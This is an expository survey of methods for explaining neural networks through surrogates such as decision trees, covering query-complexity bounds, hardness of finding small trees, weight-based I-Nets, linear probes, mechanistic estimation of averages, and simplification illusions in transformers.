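Decision trees are the next step up in complexity from juntas. An earlier method by Feldman recovers any tree of depth $r$ with roughly $2^{2r}\log d$ queries, and *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) reduces that number. Some exponential growth with depth is unavoidable, because a tree of depth $r$ can output 1 for only one combination of values of $r$ features, and Angluin's argument applies to those features.

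These counts assume yes/no features. With numerical features, queries can easily miss part of even a tree with two questions, because it may output 1 only in an interval one millionth wide. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) avoids this problem by considering trees in which every leaf has its own label. If the network answers "low" below the interval, "medium" inside it and "high" above it, repeatedly halving the search range finds the interval in about 20 queries, because each answer shows whether to search higher or lower. For a tree with $k$ such leaves and a set of $n$ possible inputs with $d$ numerical features, $2^{O(k)}(d + \log n)$ queries are enough. Similarly, networks that output probabilities or scores may be easier to explore than those that output only yes or no, because a change in the score can point towards a region that yes/no answers would not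 reveal.

### The cost of finding a small tree

A small decision tree that matches a network can be hard to find even when the network's function is known exactly. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) study an explainer who can query the network and draw real inputs, and who knows that some tree with $s$ leaves copies the network perfectly. The explainer must return a tree with $s$ leaves that is wrong on at most a small constant share of inputs. They prove that this task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. It remains hard even if the explainer receives complete descriptions of the function and the input distribution, so better access to the network does not help in general.

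The proof uses a puzzle about points joined by lines, in which the goal is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. Koch and colleagues turn each such drawing into a function with one yes/no feature per point. The function outputs 1 when exactly two features are on and a line joins their points. A tree can begin by testing the chosen points. If they are all off, no line has both ends on, and the tree can output 0. This takes one test if a single point touches every line, but one test per line if the lines are all separate. A smaller set of points gives a smaller tree, so a method that always found the smallest tree would also solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard. The full proof enlarges the function so that the tests of the chosen points account for most of the tree's size, and shows that this remains true even if the tree is allowed a few errors.

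Earlier proofs of this kind covered only learning from random examples. They built the puzzle's solution into the function, so answering a query would have required solving the puzzle first. In the newer construction, anyone can answer a query by looking at the lines.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) prove in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the task stays NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than the smallest one by any constant factor. The best known method for arbitrary input distributions (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) takes time $d^{O(\log s)}$. Its tree can also have that many leaves, which is too many for a readable surrogate. Koch and colleagues consider it reasonable to conjecture that no method using queries can do better.

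The difficulty comes from requiring the copy to be a readable tree. If a small tree matches the network, polynomial-time methods can use queries to find an equivalent or nearly equivalent function in another form, such as a polynomial or a three-layer logical formula. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, also lists decision trees among the functions that a learner can recover efficiently by combining ordinary and equivalence queries. Finding a tree is harder with random examples alone. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows under a standard assumption that no polynomial-time method can always use such examples to find a tree that does even slightly better than a coin toss.

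All of these results describe what happens as trees grow. For very small trees, an exhaustive search is possible. With 30 yes/no features and a depth of three, a program can try every feature at the top node, at each of the two nodes below it, and at each of the four nodes below those. The two sides of a node do not affect each other, so the program evaluates only about $4 \times 30^3$, or 108,000, questions at the lowest level. At depth ten the number is about $3 \times 10^{17}$. A program can therefore usually optimise a tree that is small enough to read at a glance, at least for a given sample of queries.

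Larger trees are easier to learn if the inputs are uniformly distributed. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the fastest known method. It measures each feature's influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the network's output. An explainer can estimate this by querying pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. Influence can identify relevant features that the Gini gain misses. In the earlier example, where approval requires exactly one of two conditions to hold, both conditions had a Gini gain of zero, but each has an influence of 1.

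An earlier greedy method always asked about the most influential feature, which can lead to a tree much larger than necessary. The 2021 method tries several of the most influential features at each node and keeps the best result. The number it tries grows only as a power of $\log s$, and the resulting running time is

$$\text{poly}(d)\cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}.$$

When $s$ and $d$ are both 1,000, $d^{\log d}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $s^{\log\log s}$ is about $10^{10}$, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the exponents leave out constant factors. The method also works when no small tree copies the network exactly, as is usual for surrogates. It then returns a tree with $s$ leaves whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for that size.

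In *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked whether polynomial time is possible for uniformly distributed inputs. They suggested that choosing several levels of the tree at once from a short list of candidates would be enough. The problem appears to have still been open in mid-2026. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026), which analyses greedy methods for a wider class of input distributions, still cites the 2021 method. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) also cites it and relies on its running time.

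Real inputs are rarely uniform, so anyone using such a method would want a warning when the assumption fails. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) studies learners that must either return a nearly optimal surrogate or report that the inputs do not fit their assumption. It shows that wherever finding the best surrogate from random examples is hard, as researchers believe it is for juntas and decision trees, this task is hard even with queries.

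Even if every faithful tree is too large to build or read, the explainer can still examine parts of one. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes a method that computes a single path through a surrogate tree without building the rest. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but the path for one input has at most 30 tests. The values of the features tested on that path together nearly determine the output. The method checks this by fixing those features, randomising the others and querying the network.

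Each path is a local explanation, but all the paths belong to the same tree, so they cannot contradict one another as separately fitted local surrogates can. Computing the first few levels of the tree also gives a partial global explanation. The guarantee assumes uniformly distributed inputs and allows the method to fail for a small share of them. A reader who sees only a few paths cannot know what the other billion leaves contain.

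### When the network is known and the inputs are not

Suppose the explainer has unlimited queries and computing power, and so knows the network's output for every possible input. What remains unknown is how often each input occurs. Boix-Adserà isolates this problem in a definition called PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The explainer receives the network $f$ itself and $n$ inputs drawn from an unknown distribution $P$, and must return a surrogate $g$ from a permitted class $\mathcal{G}$. Distillation succeeds, for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if

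$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)\neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

whatever $P$ is and whichever network from a given class the explainer receives. The outer probability is over the draw of the $n$ inputs. In ordinary PAC learning, the learner sees only the correct labels of the drawn inputs. Here the labels cost nothing, so $n$ counts only how many real inputs the explainer needs to see.

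Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect if it can succeed for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero. Perfect distillation takes at most about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ real inputs, provided that the possible inputs can be listed in a sequence. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is 60 inputs, regardless of how complicated the network or the surrogates are.

The proof reuses the calculation for rare regions. It uses a growing series of finite sets that together cover all possible inputs. For each set, $\mathcal{G}$ must contain a surrogate that matches the network on every input in the set. The explainer draws $n$ inputs, finds the smallest set in the series that contains them all, and returns the matching surrogate, which can be wrong only outside that set. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of real inputs lie outside it, all $n$ draws must have missed those inputs, which has probability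 at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, let the network always output 0, and let each surrogate output 0 up to some limit and 1 above it. No surrogate is perfect, but a high enough limit makes the error as small as desired. The explainer can find a high enough limit from the 60 draws by using the largest number drawn.

This result is less relevant to readable surrogates than it seems. Boix-Adserà shows that if there are finitely many possible inputs, as there are on any computer, perfect distillation requires $\mathcal{G}$ to contain an exact copy of the network. The explainer can then return that copy without using any real inputs. But a class of small trees almost never contains such a copy.

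The more relevant task is agnostic distillation, in which the explainer looks for a surrogate whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\mathcal{G}$. This can take far more data. Suppose there are two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$, the network outputs 0 for both, and every available surrogate outputs 1 for exactly one of them. The best surrogate is wrong about the rarer input. If $a$ makes up 51% of real inputs and $b$ 49%, the explainer needs about 7,000 draws to identify the rarer one with 95% confidence. More queries would not help, because the explainer already knows both outputs.

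If there are $m$ such pairs and the surrogate must be wrong about one input in each, the number of draws needed grows in proportion to $m$, because each draw provides information about only one pair. Boix-Adserà proves that at least $m/(20{,}000\,\varepsilon^2)$ draws are necessary when $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01. With a million pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 50 million, while perfect distillation to the same precision, with $\delta = 0.05$, would take about 3,000. If there are infinitely many pairs, no finite number of draws is enough for every $P$, because for any number, some $P$ spreads the real inputs over too many pairs.

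Small trees are not that bad, because there are only so many of them. With 30 yes/no features, there are at most about 5.6 trillion trees of depth three, counting the labels at the leaves. If the explainer measures the error of all $N$ candidates on the same $n$ real inputs and keeps the best, a standard inequality guarantees a result within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

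For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ this is about 26,000 real inputs. The formula allows for the worst case, and fewer inputs are often enough. But with 300 patient records, it guarantees only that the tree's error is within 47 percentage points of the best possible.

Knowing the network does let the explainer discard some candidates before seeing any real inputs. A surrogate can never be the better choice if it is wrong on every input where another surrogate is wrong, and on other inputs too. In the earlier example, the network approves a loan when income is high and debt is low. Both "approve everyone" and "approve if income is high" are wrong about applicants with high income and high debt, but "approve everyone" is also wrong about everyone with low income, so the explainer can rule it out whatever the mix of applicants. The choice between the remaining candidates, "approve if income is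 high", "approve if debt is low" and "refuse everyone", depends on that mix.

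## Can a network be explained from its weights, without sampling inputs?

A method that builds a surrogate from a network's weights alone doesn't need to query the network, but it still needs some assumption about which inputs matter. Early rule-extraction methods worked from the weights one unit at a time. A newer approach trains a second network to convert the weights into a surrogate.

### A network that outputs decision trees

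Marton and colleagues call this second network an interpretation network, or I-Net. Its input is the list of another network's weights, and its output is a list of numbers that specify a decision tree. An earlier version produced polynomials for networks that predict numbers. The version described here produces trees for classifiers with two classes, and its training has three steps:

1. Generate an artificial data set. For each feature, the program picks one of five common families of distributions, such as the bell curve, and two random settings for it. It draws a random number of rows from the first setting and the rest from the second. The first half of the rows then get the label 0, and the second half get the label 1.
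2. Train a small network on this data set and store its weights.
3. After 9,000 repetitions, train the I-Net to output a tree for each stored network that matches that network as closely as possible.

Suppose a data set has 5,000 rows and the program draws 3,000 values of a feature from the first setting. Those values go to all 2,500 rows with label 0 and to 500 of the rows with label 1, so the feature helps to separate the classes but does not separate them perfectly. The program discards any data set whose classes a single weighted sum could separate, because the problem would be too easy.

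The loss measures fidelity. For a network $f$ and the tree $g$ that the I-Net produces from its weights, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\hat y_j \log g(x_j) + (1-\hat y_j)\log\big(1-g(x_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the network's output on input $x_j$, rounded to 0 or 1, and $g(x_j)$ is the tree's probability for class 1. The $M$ inputs are the ones on which that network was trained. The correct labels do not appear.

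The trees have a depth of three. For each of the seven questions, the I-Net outputs one score per feature, and the question uses the feature with the highest score. The I-Net also outputs a threshold for every feature, although only the chosen feature's threshold is used. Marton and colleagues include them all because a value such as 0.7 may make sense for one feature and not for another. Each of the eight leaves is a single number, the probability of class 1. With 23 features, the I-Net therefore turns 3,201 weights and constants into 330 numbers.

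The features are scaled from 0 to 1, so the thresholds have to lie in that range too. The usual curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps each raw output $z$ into this range, but the resulting thresholds tend to stay close to 0.5. The I-Net uses the steeper curve $1/(1+e^{-3z})$, which turns a raw output of 0.5 into a threshold of 0.82 instead of 0.62. Soft trees don't need this adjustment because their weights can take any value.

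The I-Net needs data only during its own training, and all of that data is artificial. To explain a new network, the I-Net takes the network's weights as input and produces a tree in one pass, without querying the network. A given I-Net always produces the same tree from the same weights, so the explanation does not vary with a sample of queries, though an I-Net trained on other artificial networks could well produce a different tree.

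### How closely the trees match

Marton and colleagues tested the I-Net on the eight networks they also explained using sampled inputs. The table shows percentage fidelity on real test cases. The last column is for an I-Net trained on an older kind of artificial data.

| Data set | Best constant answer | I-Net, ordinary tree | I-Net, soft tree | Ordinary tree, older training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
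| Titanic survival | 60.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 39.3 |
| Medical insurance | – | 82.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Breast cancer, original | 68.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 31.9 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic | 71.4 | 80.4 | 94.6 | 28.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.0 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| House loans | 86.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.1 |
| Credit card default | 74.7 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
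| Mean of all eight | – | 86.2 | 92.1 | 50.7 |

The constants are inferred from the published scores, as before. The one for Titanic comes from two trees in the preprint by Marton and colleagues, which score 39.33% and 60.67%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one tree always gave one answer and the other always gave the opposite answer.

A constant that always gives the network's most common answer would score 72.4% on average across the seven data sets where it is known, compared with 86.7% for the I-Net's ordinary trees and 94.2% for its soft trees. The I-Net is clearly better than the constant on Titanic, the first breast cancer network and house loans. On cervical cancer, its ordinary tree scores the same as the constant, and its soft tree matches the network on one more patient out of 85. On credit card default, the ordinary tree beats the constant by about 32 clients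 out of 3,000.

For each kind of tree, the I-Net had or tied for the highest fidelity on six of the eight data sets. Its ordinary trees had lower fidelity than sampled trees on medical insurance (82.7% against 90.8%) and heart disease (73.3% against 85.7%). Its soft trees did worse than sampled trees on medical insurance and the second breast cancer network. The soft trees averaged 92.1% across all eight data sets, against 82.8% for uniform queries, because they did much better on cervical cancer and credit card default. On the other six, uniform queries averaged slightly higher (96.8% against 94.6%).

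The credit card tree looks much more sensible than the sampled one with the 373,000-dollar question. It predicts a default if last month's payment was at least three months late, and no default otherwise. Its later questions change the probabilities but never the answer. Marton and colleagues found that about 29% of the real clients in the "default" branch paid on time, compared with 78% of all clients. This shows that the rule is accurate for the clients, but not that it is faithful to the network. If the network flags nearly everyone in that branch, the branch can hold only about 1% of clients, while the network flags about 25%. The tree would then leave most of the network's "default" predictions unexplained.

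### The assumption about inputs

Marton and colleagues call the I-Net "sample-free". It doesn't query the network it explains, but its training used 9,000 other networks with 5,000 inputs each, and the choice of those inputs matters a great deal.

The older method generated training data by drawing a random tree, using it to label uniformly distributed inputs, and training a network on the result. The loss also used uniform inputs. An I-Net trained this way produced ordinary trees with a mean fidelity of 50.7%, compared with 86.2% for the newer data. The difference was smaller for soft trees, at 86.4% with the older data and 92.1% with the newer.

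On seven of the eight data sets, the trees probably did badly because they gave every real test case the same answer. Their scores in the last column are exactly what a constant answer would get. That constant is the network's usual answer on three of these data sets and its less common answer on four. Real features such as payments often bunch near one end of the scale, so thresholds that divide evenly spread inputs well can leave nearly all real cases on one side.

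We can work out what even a perfectly trained I-Net would do. Let $\theta$ be a network's weights. Many artificial data sets could have led to those weights, each with its own input distribution $P$. The best tree the I-Net can output is the one with the lowest expected loss over all of them, and since $\theta$ fixes the network $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\mid\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big],$$

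where $Q_\theta$ is the average of those distributions. The right-hand side is the ordinary objective for a surrogate with the query distribution $Q_\theta$. The perfect I-Net would thus give the same tree as someone who guessed the input distribution from the weights, sampled from it and found the best tree for that sample. The guess depends on the artificial data sets that went into training.

The guess may still be better than one made without the weights. The mixed sampling scheme draws its inputs from the same five families of distributions, but its trees averaged only 73.2%, which suggests that the weights contain some information about where the training data lay. However, each of those trees used one random draw of settings, while the I-Net learned from thousands. A fairer comparison would fit one tree to queries pooled from many random draws, which would make the same assumption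 without using the weights. Marton and colleagues do not report this comparison.

In an artificial test with two features, the I-Net's tree reached a fidelity of 99.8%, while no tree fitted to sampled inputs exceeded 36.2%. The test data came from the same generator as the I-Net's training data, so the assumption about inputs was guaranteed to be correct.

The method has also been tried only on small networks, with at most 23 features, two classes and a single hidden layer of 128 units. These networks were trained with the same settings as the 9,000 networks used to train the I-Net. Explaining a network of another size requires a new I-Net, which must be trained on thousands of networks of that size. For large networks, this would take a great deal of computation.

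Another difficulty is that the I-Net receives the weights as one flat list. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the list but not the function the network computes, so the I-Net may produce a different tree for the same function. There are about $10^{215}$ ways to order 128 hidden units. Marton and colleagues leave a better representation of the weights to future work.

Someone without the training data also needs the scaling constants to convert a threshold such as 0.7 into dollars or years. As with sampled trees, they cannot tell whether a result is like the house loan tree or like the cervical cancer tree.

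### Finding a tree's steps inside the network

Boix-Adserà proposes a compromise in which the explainer runs inputs through the network and records both its final answer and the outputs of its internal units, called activations. This requires access to the network's internals, but the explainer gets more information from each input.

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a weighted sum of a network's activations often reveals intermediate facts about the input. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of activations on input $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if some fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network represents the fact linearly if there are weights $w$, with length at most some bound $\tau$, such that

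$$w\cdot\varphi(x) = h(x) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

In a decision tree, the intermediate facts are the combinations of conditions along each path from the top. For the loan network in the earlier example, they include "income is high" and "income is high and debt is low". If a network computes a small tree and represents all of these combinations linearly, the following search recovers the tree:

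1. List every single condition. With 100 yes/no features there are 200, since each feature can be true or false.
2. Run random inputs through the network. For each condition, fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts whether it holds, and measure the error. Researchers call this a linear probe.
3. Discard the conditions with a large error. Extend each remaining one with a condition on another feature, probe the new combinations, and repeat down to the chosen depth.
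4. Among all trees whose paths are on the resulting list, find the one that agrees with the network most often.

The search is fast because it discards combinations. With 100 features, there are about 2.5 billion combinations of up to five conditions. Boix-Adserà proves that under uniform inputs, a network can represent only a limited number of them with short weight vectors $w$. For combinations of $k$ conditions, the limit is $2^{3k+4}\tau^2$ times the average squared length of $\varphi(x)$. The number of features does not appear in this limit, so the list stays manageable even when there are many.

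The last step avoids the weakness of greedy tree learners. For each combination $S$ on the list, let $v_S$ be the share of inputs that satisfy $S$ and get the output 1, minus the share that satisfy $S$ and get the output 0. A leaf at $S$ with the better label contributes $|v_S|$. The best total below $S$ is then

$$B(S) = \max\Big\{|v_S|,\ \max_j\big[B(S \text{ and } x_j) + B(S \text{ and not } x_j)\big]\Big\},$$

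and the program computes it from the longest combinations upwards. (The full version also keeps count of the tree's size.) The total for the whole tree equals twice its fidelity minus 1.

In the earlier example, approval requires exactly one of two conditions to hold, and a greedy learner stops immediately. Here $v_S$ is zero at the top and after testing one condition. After testing both, each of the four combinations has $|v_S| = 1/4$, so the total is 1 and the fidelity is 100%.

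The method has weaker input requirements than ordinary surrogate fitting. Its probes use uniformly random inputs, which anyone can generate. Only the last step uses inputs from the reference distribution $P$, and the number needed grows logarithmically with the number of features.

If $P$ is uniform, the running time is polynomial, while the fastest known method that uses only queries takes more than polynomial time. For other distributions, the running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Depth matters less for uniform inputs because few of them reach the deep parts of a tree. For example, at most about 5% of uniform inputs reach level 11 in a tree with 100 leaves, so the search can stop there with little loss.

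In the experiment, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from two to five, over 100 yes/no features, and trained a five-layer network on examples from each tree. The program kept a fixed number of the best combinations at each level instead of setting a limit on the probe error.

| Tree depth | Combinations kept per level | Probes | Share of all possible probes | Inputs on which the recovered trees were right |
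|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 11% | 100% for all five |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all five |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all five |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 97% to 100% |

The networks therefore represented the steps of these trees well enough for the search to work. This is good evidence for the assumption in a favourable case, where each network had learned from a small tree and so a faithful small tree was sure to exist. Networks trained on medical or financial records may not have a faithful small tree, and Boix-Adserà acknowledges that many networks do not compute small trees.

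The table compares against an exhaustive search, so it does not show whether an ordinary greedy tree fitted to the same networks' outputs would have done as well. Query methods can also recover shallow trees with relatively few queries. The formula for Feldman's method gives roughly 7,000 at depth five with 100 features, ignoring constant factors. The advantage of using activations should appear with larger trees, which the experiment does not cover.

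A successful probe also shows only that someone can compute a combination from the activations. The network may not use that combination to compute its output. The last step chooses the tree by its agreement with the network's outputs, so the tree may match them through a different computation from the network's.

### Calculating averages from the weights

Some questions about a network can be answered without a readable model. An auditor may want only the network's average output, or the probability that its output exceeds some limit. People usually estimate such quantities by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to calculate them from the weights instead.

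A single unit's average output can sometimes be calculated without sampling inputs. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

The next layer is harder because its inputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves. But each unit adds up many of these inputs, so if the layer is wide, the sum is again close to a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the remaining differences from a bell curve with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones measure how much the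 units' outputs vary, separately and together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure the departure from one. Their method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's until it reaches the average output, without running any input through the network.

The explainer chooses $K$, the highest order of cumulant to track. For a network with layers of width $n$, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, while the calculation takes about $n^{K+1}$ steps. When $K$ is at least 3, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to about $n^K$. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the calculation takes about $n$ times fewer steps than sampling to the same accuracy. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the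 experiments used ordinary ones.

The experiments used networks with random weights, layers up to 256 units wide and bell-curve inputs. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, and with four hidden layers they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling at this width when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sobol points, the evenly spaced queries that GLEAMS uses, improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

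These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the programs often take longer to run than sampling does, because nobody has yet optimised them for the hardware.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to the limits of queries. Wu and colleagues replaced the units of the last hidden layer with units that output 1 when their summed input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output measures how often this happens. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many samples would have only a 1% chance of including such an event, so sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

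The same calculation can train a surrogate, because the loss for fitting one is also an average over inputs. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide without sampling any inputs, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation. The student was another neural network and no easier to read. The calculation also assumed that inputs follow a bell curve, so the fit still depended on a query distribution $Q$.

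All of these networks had random weights, so they computed nothing useful. Training gives the weights structure, which can make the higher-order cumulants that the method leaves out important. In an earlier project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, the same researchers found that methods with access to the weights beat simple sampling. They then moved to untrained networks to develop the theory.

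The hope of explaining trained networks without sampling rests on a conjecture that the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. It says that for any type of network, some method can estimate averages at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The method is given the network's weights and a description of its structure that is not much longer than the weights. It must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones.

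Suppose a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights starts with an estimate of zero and has no other information about the network's structure. It tests 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, where $n$ is the number of yes/no features, and the output is 1 each time. Its estimate should then rise only to $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would give an estimate of 1. Any higher estimate must be justified by the network's structure. Surrogate fitting always breaks this rule, because it uses the tested inputs to draw conclusions about all the others.

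The description of the structure is meant for a computer program, and it could be as hard for a person to understand as the network itself. A solution would therefore reliably answer specific questions, such as how often a network approves applicants with high debt, without explaining how the network decides.

In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of the centre's researchers, says they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it. The centre has also launched a contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

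The overview also describes a theoretical limit on what anyone can learn from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code would teach you nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, having its weights would be no better than being able to query it. The researchers therefore plan to record a network's structure as it forms during training, so an auditor who receives only the final weights could not use their method.

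Real inputs rarely follow a distribution that anyone can write down, so the explainer still has to learn about them from examples. Using the examples to estimate the distribution, and then calculating from the weights, can be more accurate than running the same examples through the network. Suppose the network is the single unit above, and the explainer knows that $z$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 but does not know that its mean is 0. Estimating the mean from $T$ examples and then calculating the unit's average output gives a squared error of about $0.25/T$, compared with $0.34/T$ for averaging the unit's outputs on the same examples. But if $z$ doesn't follow a bell curve, the calculated average can be wrong however many examples there are, while the average of the outputs still approaches the true value.

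## Do the same limits apply to language models?

A language model takes a text of any length and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. GPT-2, an old model still used in research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Nobody can write down how often each of these occurs, so the explainer has no formula for the reference distribution $P$. The density-ratio bound still holds, but nobody can calculate the ratio.

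No small tree can imitate a language model on every text, so researchers fit surrogates to the model's outputs on one task, to one of its components, or to the numbers that pass between its layers. They must still choose which texts to run through the model, and that choice sets the query distribution $Q$.

### Simplifying one component

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used artificial texts so that they could control which patterns the network had seen. Each text is a sequence of brackets of 20 types, and each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The number of open brackets is the nesting depth. The researchers trained small networks on 200,000 sequences with a depth of at most ten, and measured how well the networks predicted closing brackets that came at least ten positions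 after their opening brackets.

The networks were transformers, like today's large language models, but with only two layers. In a transformer, attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. The network computes a list of numbers $q_i$ for the current position $i$ and a list $k_j$ for each position $j$ up to that point, and gives position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

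($q_i$ is usually called a "query", which is unrelated to querying the network.) In the trained networks, the first layer computed the depth at each position. The second layer used the depth to put most of its weight on the latest unclosed bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer with two methods that researchers often use to make attention readable. They ran 1,000 training sequences through the network and collected the lists $q$ and $k$. One method finds the few directions in which these lists vary most and projects every list onto them. The other groups the lists into clusters and replaces each list with the centre of the nearest cluster. They then ran the network using the simplified lists and compared its predictions with those of the original network.

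With only four dimensions, the simplified network made almost all the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfectly accurate. Simplifying by clustering also worked less well on new arrangements, so judging the network by either simplified version would have underestimated how well it handled them.

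The simplified lists seem to keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. To see how projection can cause this, suppose each list contains two numbers. The first is 1 at even depths and −1 at odd depths, and the second is the depth divided by 20. Over depths 1 to 10, the second number accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so a projection onto one dimension drops nearly all of the second number. The remaining number separates depth 3 from depth 4, but not depth 2 from depth 4. If the sampled texts rarely require the network to tell depths 2 and 4 apart, the simplified network will look faithful.

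Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that uses no data. It gives all of the attention to the position with the largest weight. The simplified network matched the original well on familiar and new arrangements. On deeper nesting, where the original was right only about 75% of the time, the simplified network did slightly better, so it made the original look more capable than it was. At these depths, the original could give the right bracket the largest weight and still spread too much over others. For example, if the right bracket has a weight of 0.4 and three brackets of one wrong type have 0.2 each, the network may choose the wrong type. The simplification removes that error. Like the I-Net, it doesn't sample inputs from the network it explains, but it relies on an assumption that holds for some inputs and fails for others.

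In a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues used four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Each layer had four attention heads, which are separate attention calculations with their own lists $q$ and $k$. The researchers simplified one head at a time by projection. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. This may be because, in code that people write, the surrounding text also helps predict the next bracket.

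The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it, which requires precise matching.

These gaps have two likely causes. The 1,000 sequences may leave out the cases that matter, which a more varied sample should help fix. A feature can also be essential for unusual texts but account for little of the variation in any reasonable sample. A method that keeps the largest variation will drop such a feature, so the explainer needs more dimensions or a different measure of error. These experiments simplified only one part of a small network at a time, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying many parts at once would cause larger gaps.

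### One language model in place of another

Simplifying a component requires the weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. They might instead study a model with published weights and hope that what they learn also applies to the closed one. Both models already exist, so nobody fits a surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether such findings carry over, using eleven models from 2025 or earlier in the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

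The tests use tasks with a few fixed answers. One of them, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions about short passages. For a prompt $x$, a model's log-odds are

$$\ell(x) = \log \Pr[\text{yes} \mid x] - \log \Pr[\text{no} \mid x].$$

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between two models' log-odds over all the prompts. Chlenski and colleagues measure which parts of a prompt matter by deleting one word or sentence and recording the change in the log-odds, $\Delta\ell = \ell(x) - \ell(x')$, where $x'$ is the shortened prompt. Attribution fidelity is $r^2$ between two models' changes over all the deletions. It is high if the same deletions change both models' log-odds in the same direction and by proportional amounts.

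Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. The comparisons cover all 55 pairs of models in seven settings, including pairs in which both models are open or both are closed. Deleting single words from BoolQ prompts gave a median prediction fidelity of 0.719 and a median attribution fidelity of 0.168. Deleting whole sentences gave medians of 0.718 and 0.451. Random variation between runs does not explain the sentence result, since repeating the measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913.

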